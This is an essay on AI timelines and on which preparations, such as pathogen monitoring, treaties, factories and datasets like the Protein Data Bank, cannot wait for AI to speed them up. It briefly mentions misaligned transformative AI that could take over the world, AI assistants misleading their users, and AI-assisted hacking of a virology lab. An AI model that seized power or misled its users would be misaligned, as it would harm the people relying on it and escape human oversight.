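An AI that could design a vaccine in a minute would have saved Moderna only about two days in developing its COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. Moderna settled the design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, and most of the eleven months in between went on making doses and testing them in people.

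Some of those months came from rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Watney warns in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that AI could supply many more plausible drug candidates while trials stay slow and expensive, which would lengthen the queue for trials.

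Long-term observation is the clearest example of preparation that AI cannot shorten. In 1948, researchers began following residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to find out what leads to heart disease. Learning how people's habits at 40 affect their hearts at 70 requires 30 years of records, and AI can help only if someone has already kept them.

Factories and machines are quicker. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from a technical series that works out Binder's argument in detail, gives one to two years for most factories. For equipment, the waits range from weeks for standard machines to more than a year for specialised ones. The fastest large factory it cites, Tesla's in Shanghai, took 168 days. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, collects production times, and separates the time it takes to make something from the time a customer spends waiting in line:

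| Product | Time to make | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chips | about 90 days per wafer | hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Drugs grown in living cells | 30–60 days per culture | the growth of the cells |
| Precast concrete | about 2 weeks of curing | chemistry |
| Large power transformers | 3 months | fabrication, but buyers wait years because of backlogs |
| Ships | 12 months for the hull | assembly, again behind backlogs of years |

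A buyer who orders a transformer today waits mostly for the manufacturer to fill earlier orders. More factories would shorten that wait, but they would not shorten processes limited by how fast cells divide.

Treaties vary most in how long they take. As Watney notes, it took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The final talks in Moscow, in July 1963, lasted less than two weeks. Rivalry, mistrust and earlier failed talks took up most of the 18 years, and better drafting would have saved little time. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025, but left an annex on sharing pathogen samples for later talks and required 60 ratifications before the agreement takes effect.

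Training people also takes years. A British doctor spends about five years at medical school and then two in supervised practice. AI tutors might shorten the study, but supervised practice depends on patients turning up with the illnesses a new doctor needs to see.

### Shortages of power and memory in 2026

Spending more can shorten many waits. The AI industry has plenty of money, so its own shortages are a good test of how quickly spending can relieve a shortage.

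Before a new power plant in the United States can supply the grid, its developer must ask the grid operator for a connection, wait while engineers study how the plant would affect the grid, sign an agreement and build. In regions with data, half of the plants completed in 2025 took more than five years from request to operation, according to *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. The previous edition (2025) reported that the median time rose from under two years for plants built in 2000–2007 to over four years for those built in 2018–2024.

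At the end of 2025, about 8,200 projects were waiting to connect to the grid, and many will never be built. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. The association also reports that projects took a median of well over three years just to reach a signed agreement.

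Much of that time is administrative, and people can cut it without help from AI. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, changed its procedures in 2023. Its *Interconnection Reform Progress Fact Sheet* (2025) promised agreements within one to two years, but also listed 46 gigawatts of projects that already had agreements and were not yet operating. Nationally, projects with 549 gigawatts of capacity had a draft or signed agreement at the end of 2025 but were not yet running. If the whole process takes five years and the agreement takes three of them, instant paperwork would still leave two years, making the process 2.5 times as fast.

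The five-year figure is limited evidence about the effect of money, because plants completed in 2025 typically joined the queue around 2020, before the rush to power AI. Requests to connect gas plants have since jumped, and the gas capacity in the queue grew 86% in 2025 alone. It will take some years to learn how quickly those plants are completed, which is itself a sign that the grid responds slowly.

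Memory chips have been scarce in 2026 because AI data centres need more of them than manufacturers can make. Micron, one of the three largest makers, broke ground on a new factory in Idaho in September 2022, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. High prices let the richest buyers outbid everyone else for the chips available now but do little to increase supply this year. A commenter on *Part 1* thought memory was a good indicator of what a shortage would look like in a suddenly accelerating economy.

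### A pathogen network and a stock of masks

The detection network described at the start of the report involves several of these waits. Its builders must design it, sign agreements with water companies, hospitals and ministries, fit out a laboratory, install samplers and hire staff. To detect unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones, they also need a baseline of the normal mix of viruses in sewage, which changes with the seasons, so that they can recognise an unusual result.

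The durations below are invented, in months, for a medium-sized country.

| Part | Thinking time | Fixed time | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 0 | choosing sites, comparing methods, writing software |
| Agreements | 3 | 9 | drafting contracts, answering legal questions |
| Laboratory and samplers | 1 | 8 | comparing suppliers, planning the installation |
| Staff | 2 | 6 | training materials, some of the analysis |
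| Baseline | 0 | 12 | reading the samples |

The design comes first. The agreements, the laboratory and the hiring can then proceed at the same time, and the baseline starts when all three are ready. Today the network takes 30 months, with 6 for the design, 12 for the slowest of the three parallel steps and 12 for the baseline. With unlimited AI thinking, the design would take no time and the slowest parallel step would take 9 months, but the baseline would still take 12. The total would be 21 months, about 1.4 times as fast.

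If the ministries agreed to sign on the first day, that would save only one month, because the laboratory would still take eight. Shortening the baseline would save far more. If AI could work out what is normal from three months of samples plus records from similar cities, the total would fall from 21 months to 12. The best use of AI for a network like this one is probably to reduce how much observation it needs, but that depends on some other city having started monitoring early.

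Protective equipment has a simpler bottleneck, which is factory output. If a country wants reusable respirators for ten million essential workers and its factories make 500,000 a month, building the stock takes 20 months. Adding a second set of production lines that takes six months to install and doubles output would cut this to 13 months (three million respirators in the first six months, then a million a month). AI can do little here except perhaps improve the design, which matters less than having any respirator at all. If the country waits until an outbreak begins to start production, it will have 1.5 million respirators after three months, and other countries will be trying to buy them.

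Some of the work can wait, because the software that reads the network's data will be much better in a few years, and so will vaccine design. The builders could use adequate software now and put their effort into the agreements, the samplers and the first winter's samples.

An attacker may face shorter waits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. One of his examples is somebody using AI to hack a virology laboratory. Hacking is mostly thinking, which AI accelerates, whereas respirators and sewage samples are mostly fixed time. (Making a weapon from a pathogen still takes laboratory work, so the attacker has fixed time too.)

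### AI could shorten the waiting as well

AI might shorten the time counted as fixed by replacing an experiment with a simulation, designing a trial that needs fewer months, running laboratories with robots around the clock, or helping negotiators find a deal. If so, treating *f* as constant exaggerates the case for building early.

More money and better recruitment can shorten some waits. A vaccine trial has to run until enough participants catch the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. If a trial needs 150 infections and 0.5% of participants fall ill each month, it takes three months with 10,000 participants and one month with 30,000. But if the regulator also wants two months of safety data after the last dose, adding participants does not shorten that wait.

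MacAskill and Moorhouse think good simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields including synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. They expect AI scientists to direct people in running more experiments in parallel at first, and robots to take over later. But researchers still have to check a simulation against reality before a regulator will trust it with people's lives, and checking a simulation of a drug's effects over five years requires data that someone has collected over five years.

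How much this matters for progress as a whole depends on how easily thinking can replace physical labour and equipment, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine thinking, *C*, with physical labour and equipment, *P*, as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, taking the 0.7 from labour's share of research spending. In this formula, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, and tenfold faster progress requires an initial jump in thinking only about 3.7 times bigger than it would otherwise need. With the same weights but an elasticity of one half, research input is 1/(0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*). If *P* stays at today's level, research input can then never exceed 3.3 times its present value, however much thinking increases. Nobody has measured the elasticity for research that AI does.

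Another of their footnotes, based on a point by the economist Phil Trammell, models research in which a growing share of the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still above their tenfold mark, but they concede that the case no longer seems clear, especially since the easiest discoveries come first.

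Negotiation is harder to judge, because there is little evidence of AI shortening a treaty. AI could reduce thinking time by translating, drafting and searching for compromises. It could also make verification cheaper, which would remove one reason for mistrust. But ministers would still have to persuade their own parties and parliaments, and many of them would want to consult people rather than accept an AI's assurance. Governments can save some time by waiving notice periods and calling emergency sessions, but a preparation that depends on every government waiving its rules may not be ready in time.

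The formula can account for this objection. If other methods divide the fixed time by *r*, the lead time is *f*/*r* + *c*/*s*. In the earlier example with *s* at 10, raising *r* from 1 to 2 cuts the lead time from 2.1 years to 1.1. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 instead saves about a month. Anyone who wants a preparation sooner should therefore look for ways to shorten the wait, and the gains could be large where that wait is for machines, builders or a place in a queue.

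### Robots that build robots

The strongest version of the objection is that AI could shorten those waits. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, robot factories could build more robot factories, and physical capacity would compound the way AI research effort does. They describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace those workers, and finally machines at the scale of molecules build things even faster. They think the stock of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

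Davidson and Hadshar also expect all this to start later than the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one. They estimate that the first doublings would take roughly a year each, although their appendix ends with a looser "few years". In one of their two methods, a robot that costs about $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year pays for itself in five months. But new factories take one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building them in weeks. Construction time therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, before they allow for cheaper AI labour.

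The first stage could come sooner because it needs no new robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, and AI would also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. At ten times the output, the country in the example could make its ten million respirators in two months instead of 20.

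The threefold gain looks too high. According to *Part 3*, a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and AI could plausibly close only a third of that gap, a gain of little more than 10%. The two works measure productivity differently, but with the smaller gain the total comes to about 4.5-fold, and the respirators would take four and a half months. This estimate also assumes that the factories have enough fabric and machines to keep the extra workers busy.

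Using official tables of what each American industry buys from every other, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. He expects today's economy to take several years to reorganise for this. Electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling and two for the next.

*Part 3* explains why delays matter more as growth speeds up. If each unit of capital produces *k* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the economy grows at a rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *k*e^(−*gL*). With *k* = 1 and no delay, the economy doubles every 8 months. A one-year delay stretches this to about 15 months. If capital then becomes ten times as productive but the delay stays the same, the doubling time falls to just under 5 months, so growth is only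 about three times as fast. Growth has no absolute ceiling, unlike the speed-up of a single project, but each further improvement in productivity adds less to it.

An industrial explosion would eventually remove many of the delays in this section. Robot crews working day and night might build a factory in three to six months, according to *Part 1*, and a larger industry could clear the backlog of transformers, fill warehouses with respirators and equip thousands of laboratories. Wafers might pass through a chip factory in a month. *Part 3* assumes that growing cell cultures and curing concrete would take as long as they do now, even with advanced AI. It also allows no time for permits and other regulation, which is reasonable for estimating the fastest possible growth but not for predicting when a plant will open. Neither paper gives a way to shorten a trial's follow-up, the year a network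 needs to cover every season, or the wait for a sixtieth ratification.

The objection is also of limited help to someone preparing now, because they may need facilities before robots can speed up construction. If robots take a year or more to double at first, most laboratories, power plants and chip factories in use early in the transition will be ones that people have already built or started. For example, a project needed in 2031 would still face delays that robots won't remove until 2035. Davidson and Hadshar also note that some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion is under way, because researchers would lack the physical means to run experiments.

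One reader of *Part 1* thought that advanced chip-making, with its complex machines and long lead times, could plausibly hold back the whole expansion after a few doublings at the latest. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital the expanding economy needs, so it can compensate for long lead times by building a bigger chip industry, but said they had not investigated the question in detail. A bigger industry is a solution only if someone orders the extra factories years before anyone needs their chips.

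## Does a faster transition strengthen the case for building early?

How long a chipmaker has to order those factories depends on when AI starts to help and how fast events move after that, which people often confuse. A transition could begin in 2028 and last twenty years, or begin in 2040 and last one year.

Let *T* be the number of years until AI can help substantially with a problem. The response window, *W*, is the time from then until the deadline for solving it, which is *T* + *W* years from now. A later transition lengthens *T*, while a faster one shortens *W* and usually also increases *s*, the factor by which AI speeds up thinking.

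People who wait begin at *T* and need *f* + *c*/*s* years, which is the fixed time plus whatever thinking time is left once AI helps. Waiting fails if

*f* + *c*/*s* > *W*

People who start now work at today's speed but have until the deadline. They succeed if

*f* + *c* ≤ *T* + *W*

When both conditions hold, the project is ready in time only if people start today, so building early is decisive. *T* appears only in the second condition, so a later date lets people finish more in time but does not make waiting any safer.

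This is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not a model from the literature. It assumes that a project's steps happen one after another, that AI doesn't help before *T*, and that an unfinished project is worth nothing.

### A dataset, a theoretical result and a treaty

Suppose AI starts to help in four years. In a slow transition, the response window is three years and AI makes thinking five times as fast. In a fast one, the window is one year and AI makes thinking 20 times as fast. The deadline is then seven years away in the slow case and five in the fast one.

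| Project | Fixed time | Thinking time | Years needed if people wait, slow (3 available) | Years needed if people wait, fast (1 available) | Years needed if people start now (7 or 5 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.05 | 3 |
| Theoretical result | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Treaty | 6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 6.03 | 6.5 |

In the slow transition, people can wait to start the dataset and still finish it almost ten months before the deadline. In the fast transition, waiting would make it just over a year late, because AI cannot shorten the two years of measurements, so people have to start beforehand. If they knew the deadline was exactly five years away, they could delay starting by up to two years.

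The theoretical result can wait in both the slow and the fast transition. Someone who starts on it now will have it in three years, while AI would produce it after 4.6 years in the slow transition or 4.15 in the fast one. Early work therefore brings the result forward by about 19 months in the slow transition and 14 in the fast one, so early work is worth a little less when the transition is fast.

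Waiting to start work on the treaty fails whether the transition is slow or fast. In the slow transition, governments that start now finish six months before the deadline. In the fast one, they finish 18 months after the deadline even if they start now, so the effort would do more good elsewhere. It might go toward a pause in AI development, which would make the treaty achievable if it moved the deadline back by 18 months.

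So a faster transition strengthens the case for starting the dataset, weakens it slightly for the theoretical result and removes it for the treaty. With these windows, speed matters most for projects with one to three years of fixed time. Most projects with less than one year can wait whether the transition is fast or slow, while projects with more than three years can't wait in either case.

For projects that consist almost entirely of thinking, the effect of a faster transition depends on how *s* and *W* change together. If a project has no fixed time, AI can get through *s* × *W* years of human thinking before the deadline. That is 15 years' worth in the slow transition and 20 in the fast one, so more theory can safely wait in a fast transition. This advantage disappears once a project has four months of fixed time, because both transitions then allow about 13 years of thinking. It would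 also disappear if the fast window lasted only six months, because AI would get through only ten years' worth.

The assumption that unfinished work is worth nothing counts most heavily against long projects. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union sawed nuclear bombers in half and left the halves on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time. If negotiators worked out how to verify an agreement on AI but the deadline arrived before anyone signed it, their work would still be useful, and a later treaty might then take much less than six years.

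### When nobody knows the date

Nobody knows *T*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI. Transformative AI in his sense could also take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He treats this date as the deadline by which work should have paid off, so it is closer to *T* + *W* than to *T*.

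Ord argues for such a wide range because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that only their own side is right, and because many of them are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. In the forecast Ord discusses, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

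Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts on AI. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing one expert to believe would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

Ord's example of planning under this uncertainty is a book. It takes about five years to have real influence, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let readers absorb it. For some years he thought there was no longer time for another one. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without this risk. (The chance that AI makes a book's contents obsolete is a separate discount.)

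A project with an 80% chance of being ready in time has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a quick alternative to be the better choice. On the Kokotajlo forecast, the chance is about half, so the project would have to be roughly twice as valuable. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

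Projects whose growth compounds gain most from the chance that the deadline comes late. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, had more than 10,000 members 17 years after Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009. Suppose again that a cause grows by 20% a year, and that the deadline is equally likely to be 3, 12 or 25 years away. By the deadline, the cause would have grown about 35-fold on average. Someone who planned only for the middle date would expect 9-fold growth, about a quarter of the average.

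However, a small group that is ready early may achieve more than a large one in a crowded field, so a group's size at the deadline is not a full measure of its usefulness. Ord makes a similar point about AI safety and governance, where fewer people work now than will later. This makes direct work today more valuable, and in some cases that gain is larger than the value slower projects lose from the risk of being late.

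### Hedging against an early date

The same reasoning supports hedging, which here means giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. Suppose an early date has a 20% chance and a late one 80%, and that a given improvement in preparation does three times as much good if the date is early. With logarithmic returns, as before, effort should be proportional to probability times importance, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.8. Preparations for an early date then get about 43% of the effort instead of 20%.

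Ord thinks governments do far too little of this, but he suspects that professionals already working on the AI transition may do too much, betting on an early date more than hedging against one. He also warns officials against picking whichever date suits them from the range that experts find credible, and against waiting until the experts agree, which will probably not happen until the transition is under way. By then, only projects that fit inside the response window can still succeed.

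Ord told Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only the plan and the eruption comes in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. He wants different people to specialise in different dates, so that together they cover the range.

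Whether a project is worth attempting can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Ord sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but he thinks this could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. Preparations for a late date should depend less on today's leaders and technology. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, and the United States will have a different president.

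Early arrival and a fast transition are probably correlated. If transformative AI arrived within two years, Ord would bet that an AI company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. *T* and *W* would then both be short, and few long projects could finish in time. Averaging over dates and speeds separately would understate how likely this is.

Starting the dataset early is decisive only if the transition is fast and the deadline is at least three years away. If the transition has a 50% chance of being fast, and a fast transition has a 70% chance of leaving at least three years, the chance that both hold is 35%. Starting the treaty early is decisive at either speed, provided the deadline is at least six and a half years away. Ord's forecast implies a roughly 75% chance of that. (These figures leave out the chance that governments never agree.)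 Better information about speed would therefore help most with the decision about the dataset, while better information about when the deadline falls would help most with the decision about the treaty.

### Forecasts between 2027 and 2050

The forecasts available in November 2026 differ enough to change what people should build. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

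The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) points to dates about twenty years later. The institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

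Part of the gap comes from timing and assumptions. The panel answered in the spring, months before METR's report on Anthropic, and did not have to assume that AI development would go ahead at full speed. The definitions also differ, but both are demanding, so this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of the METR report, from which they infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. Their extrapolation of the recent trend in research taste, roughly skill at choosing worthwhile research, gives a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and from staff estimates of their own productivity, mid-2028.

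These results depend heavily on one company and one report. METR states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. According to The Indian Express, METR also rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. This makes AI's contribution a more likely explanation, but does not show that this contribution will keep growing.

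In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. This is a reason to doubt that full automation is a year away. It does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone.

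Recent experience is evidence against the later dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. An 18-month record is weak evidence about 2047, but it gives some reason to expect AI sooner than the panel's medians.

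The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A date that can move by three years in an autumn is useful for deciding what to hedge against, but it is too unstable to be a plan's only deadline.

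Planners can combine the two groups' forecasts. Suppose they give equal weight to a 50% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures range, and to a 2% chance, a guess at what the panel's late medians imply. The combined chance is 26%. Any project that finishes after 2027 and must be ready before such AI arrives then loses at least a quarter of its expected value, and a five-year project loses more. This is a serious loss, but many long projects are still worth starting. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and rejects plans that need more time than that, as well as plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

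Estimates of speed are even rougher. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. In August, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the probability of a very fast transition, because developers must train a new model before they benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, added limits to the time between an automated coder and AI that surpasses top experts. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He chose these limits by judgement rather than measurement, but they are consistent with both the one-year and the three-year windows in the example.

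### Which capabilities arrive first

A single *T* is a simplification, because AI will not become useful for every problem at once. If AI can cause a problem before it can help solve it, there is no response window, and even a short project cannot wait. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order in which AI changes the world would affect priorities at least as much as the date, and describes three possible paths.

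In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads very quickly to superintelligence. Institutions would still be much like today's when it arrives. The urgent preparations are ways to automate safety research and perhaps an agreement to slow down. Most other preparations can wait for superintelligent AI, provided it is safe.

In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up work and research across many industries, while people remain necessary. Society gets some practice handling AI agents of roughly human ability, but governments may fall behind industry and many people may lose their jobs. It would then make sense to start developing legal rules for such agents and ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated, because these matter most in the years before superintelligence arrives.

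If "epistemics" come first, AI improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can do most work alone. More preparation can then wait, because people would face later problems with better judgement and better ways to reach agreements. Forethought would lay the groundwork now for ambitious coordination and put less effort into plans that rely on today's ways of making decisions. It would also guard against AI assistants that mislead their users, since widespread bad advice could leave people worse prepared than before.

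The treaty example shows how much the order can matter. In the fast transition, AI starts to help in year four and the deadline is in year five. Suppose instead that AI which is good at negotiation arrives in year one, while the deadline stays the same. Governments then have four years with AI's help instead of one. That is still too short for six years of fixed time. But if AI also halves the fixed time, governments that wait until year one need just over three years and can finish before the deadline, which they originally would have missed even by starting immediately.

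Ord's comments to Wiblin give some reason to doubt that this help will come early. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but lacks experience and has not yet earned people's trust. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job, although many copies could pool what they learn. Negotiation relies heavily on experience and trust, so AI may become excellent at mathematics well before a foreign ministry can use it to settle a treaty.

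Forethought considers the silent path less likely than many people assume, because today's AI already seems close to causing other large changes and technology rarely advances in big jumps. It also thinks people could influence the order of events, for instance by investing in coordination tools and speeding up their adoption. The evidence from Anthropic fits the silent path somewhat better, at least for now. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the recent acceleration are unreleased, so a ministry or a hospital cannot use them. For these institutions, *T* starts later than for the company, but the deadline may be the same.

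## Which data and tools become more valuable as AI improves?

The records, instruments and procedures that a hospital or ministry already has when a powerful AI model arrives partly determine what its staff can do with the model. Better AI makes some of these resources more useful and others unnecessary.

In the simplest case, an asset is useful in proportion to the ability of the AI that people use with it, and AI also makes the asset cheaper to reproduce. Let *A* be AI's ability, set at 1 today, *v* what the asset contributes today, and *c* what it would cost to reproduce today. Then

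value in use = *v* × *A*

cost of reproduction = *c* / *A*

The asset is worth the smaller of its value in use and its cost of reproduction, because nobody has to pay more for it than a copy would cost. While the value in use is smaller, better AI makes the asset worth more, so it is a complement to AI. Once *A* passes √(*c*/*v*), the cost of reproduction is smaller, and better AI makes the asset worth less, so it becomes a substitute.

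AI does little to lower the cost of the measurements behind many datasets. If measuring costs *m*, the cost of reproducing the dataset becomes *m* + *c*/*A*. The table compares two invented examples, a rulebook that experts write from what they already know and a set of measurements. Each contributes £1 million today and would cost £100 million to reproduce, but measuring accounts for £80 million of the second example's cost.

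| AI's ability | Value in use (£m) | Cost of a new rulebook (£m) | Rulebook is worth (£m) | Cost of new measurements (£m) | Measurements are worth (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 82 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 80.4 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |

The rulebook gains value until AI is ten times as capable as it is today and then loses nearly all its value, while the measurements keep gaining value until AI is about 80 times as capable. The table leaves out time. Including it would favour the measurements further, because a cheap copy that takes two years of measuring may arrive too late.

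### Fifty years of protein structures

The best-known dataset of this kind is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does and which drugs will stick to it. To find the shape, researchers usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the position of each atom from how the X-rays scatter. This can take months or years for a difficult protein.

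The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* explains that about 60,000 structural biologists contributed them and that anyone may use them free for any purpose. The archive adopted a common file format in 1976. Journals and funders later required researchers to deposit their structures as a condition of publishing. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* attributes this requirement to pressure from the scientists themselves.

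*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. Sharing the results cost far less. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* lists a budget of about $5 million a year for the archive's American partner. Even at that rate for all fifty years, that partner would have spent $250 million, little more than 1% of the cost of the experiments, though partners in Europe and Japan have their own budgets. Scientists were doing most of the experiments anyway, and a small extra expense turned their scattered results into data a computer could learn from.

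The full benefit of that took a long time to arrive. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* dates the first successful neural network for predicting part of a protein's structure to 1996, and many others followed. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test.

AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into a three-dimensional shape by comparing its predictions with the measured structures in the archive.

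*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes a further step, in which DeepMind's researchers used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences and kept only the high-confidence predictions. They then trained the same design again from scratch on a mixture of measured and predicted structures, altering the inputs so that the new network could not easily repeat the old one's answers. The new network was considerably more accurate.

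The blind test also depended on unpublished measurements. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. So when AlphaFold succeeded, biologists had good reason to trust the result straight away.

Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with a designer of new proteins. Liang and Zardecki (2025) write in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that the prizewinning work depended critically on open access to the Protein Data Bank. They work for the archive, but DeepMind's account of AlphaFold's training supports their claim.

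### Solving structures after AlphaFold

DeepMind and its partners published about 300,000 predicted protein structures in 2021 and have since published more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match what AlphaFold did in one year.

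Measuring 214 million structures at $100,000 each would cost about $21 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, so the figure is a poor guide to what the predictions are worth. The $19 billion figure for the archive calls for the same caution, because it measures the cost of replacing the archive rather than the good it does.

AlphaFold can now replace the experiment for a biologist who needs only the rough shape of an ordinary protein. But researchers still determine structures experimentally. The Protein Data Bank had just over 180,000 structures in 2021, and *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes* counts 238,089 on 20 June 2025, an increase of roughly 15,000 a year. Grants and habits change slowly, so this growth alone doesn't show that each new structure is worth its cost.

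Many kinds of experimental data probably become more valuable as AI improves. AlphaFold makes experiments quicker, but researchers still compare its predictions with large numbers of measured structures to find out where it fails (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*). Experimental data are also still scarce where drug developers most need them. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), the structural biologist Frank von Delft says that there are "astonishingly little data" on how drugs interact with their targets. Newer models such as OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 predict how proteins bind to small molecules, and their developers say that more measurements of this binding would greatly improve the models.

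AlphaFold made additional protein structures of a familiar kind less valuable, and made structures that show something it predicts badly more valuable. The archive as a whole became more valuable because developers can train each new generation of models on it.

### Cyc, cheap genomes and half a million blood samples

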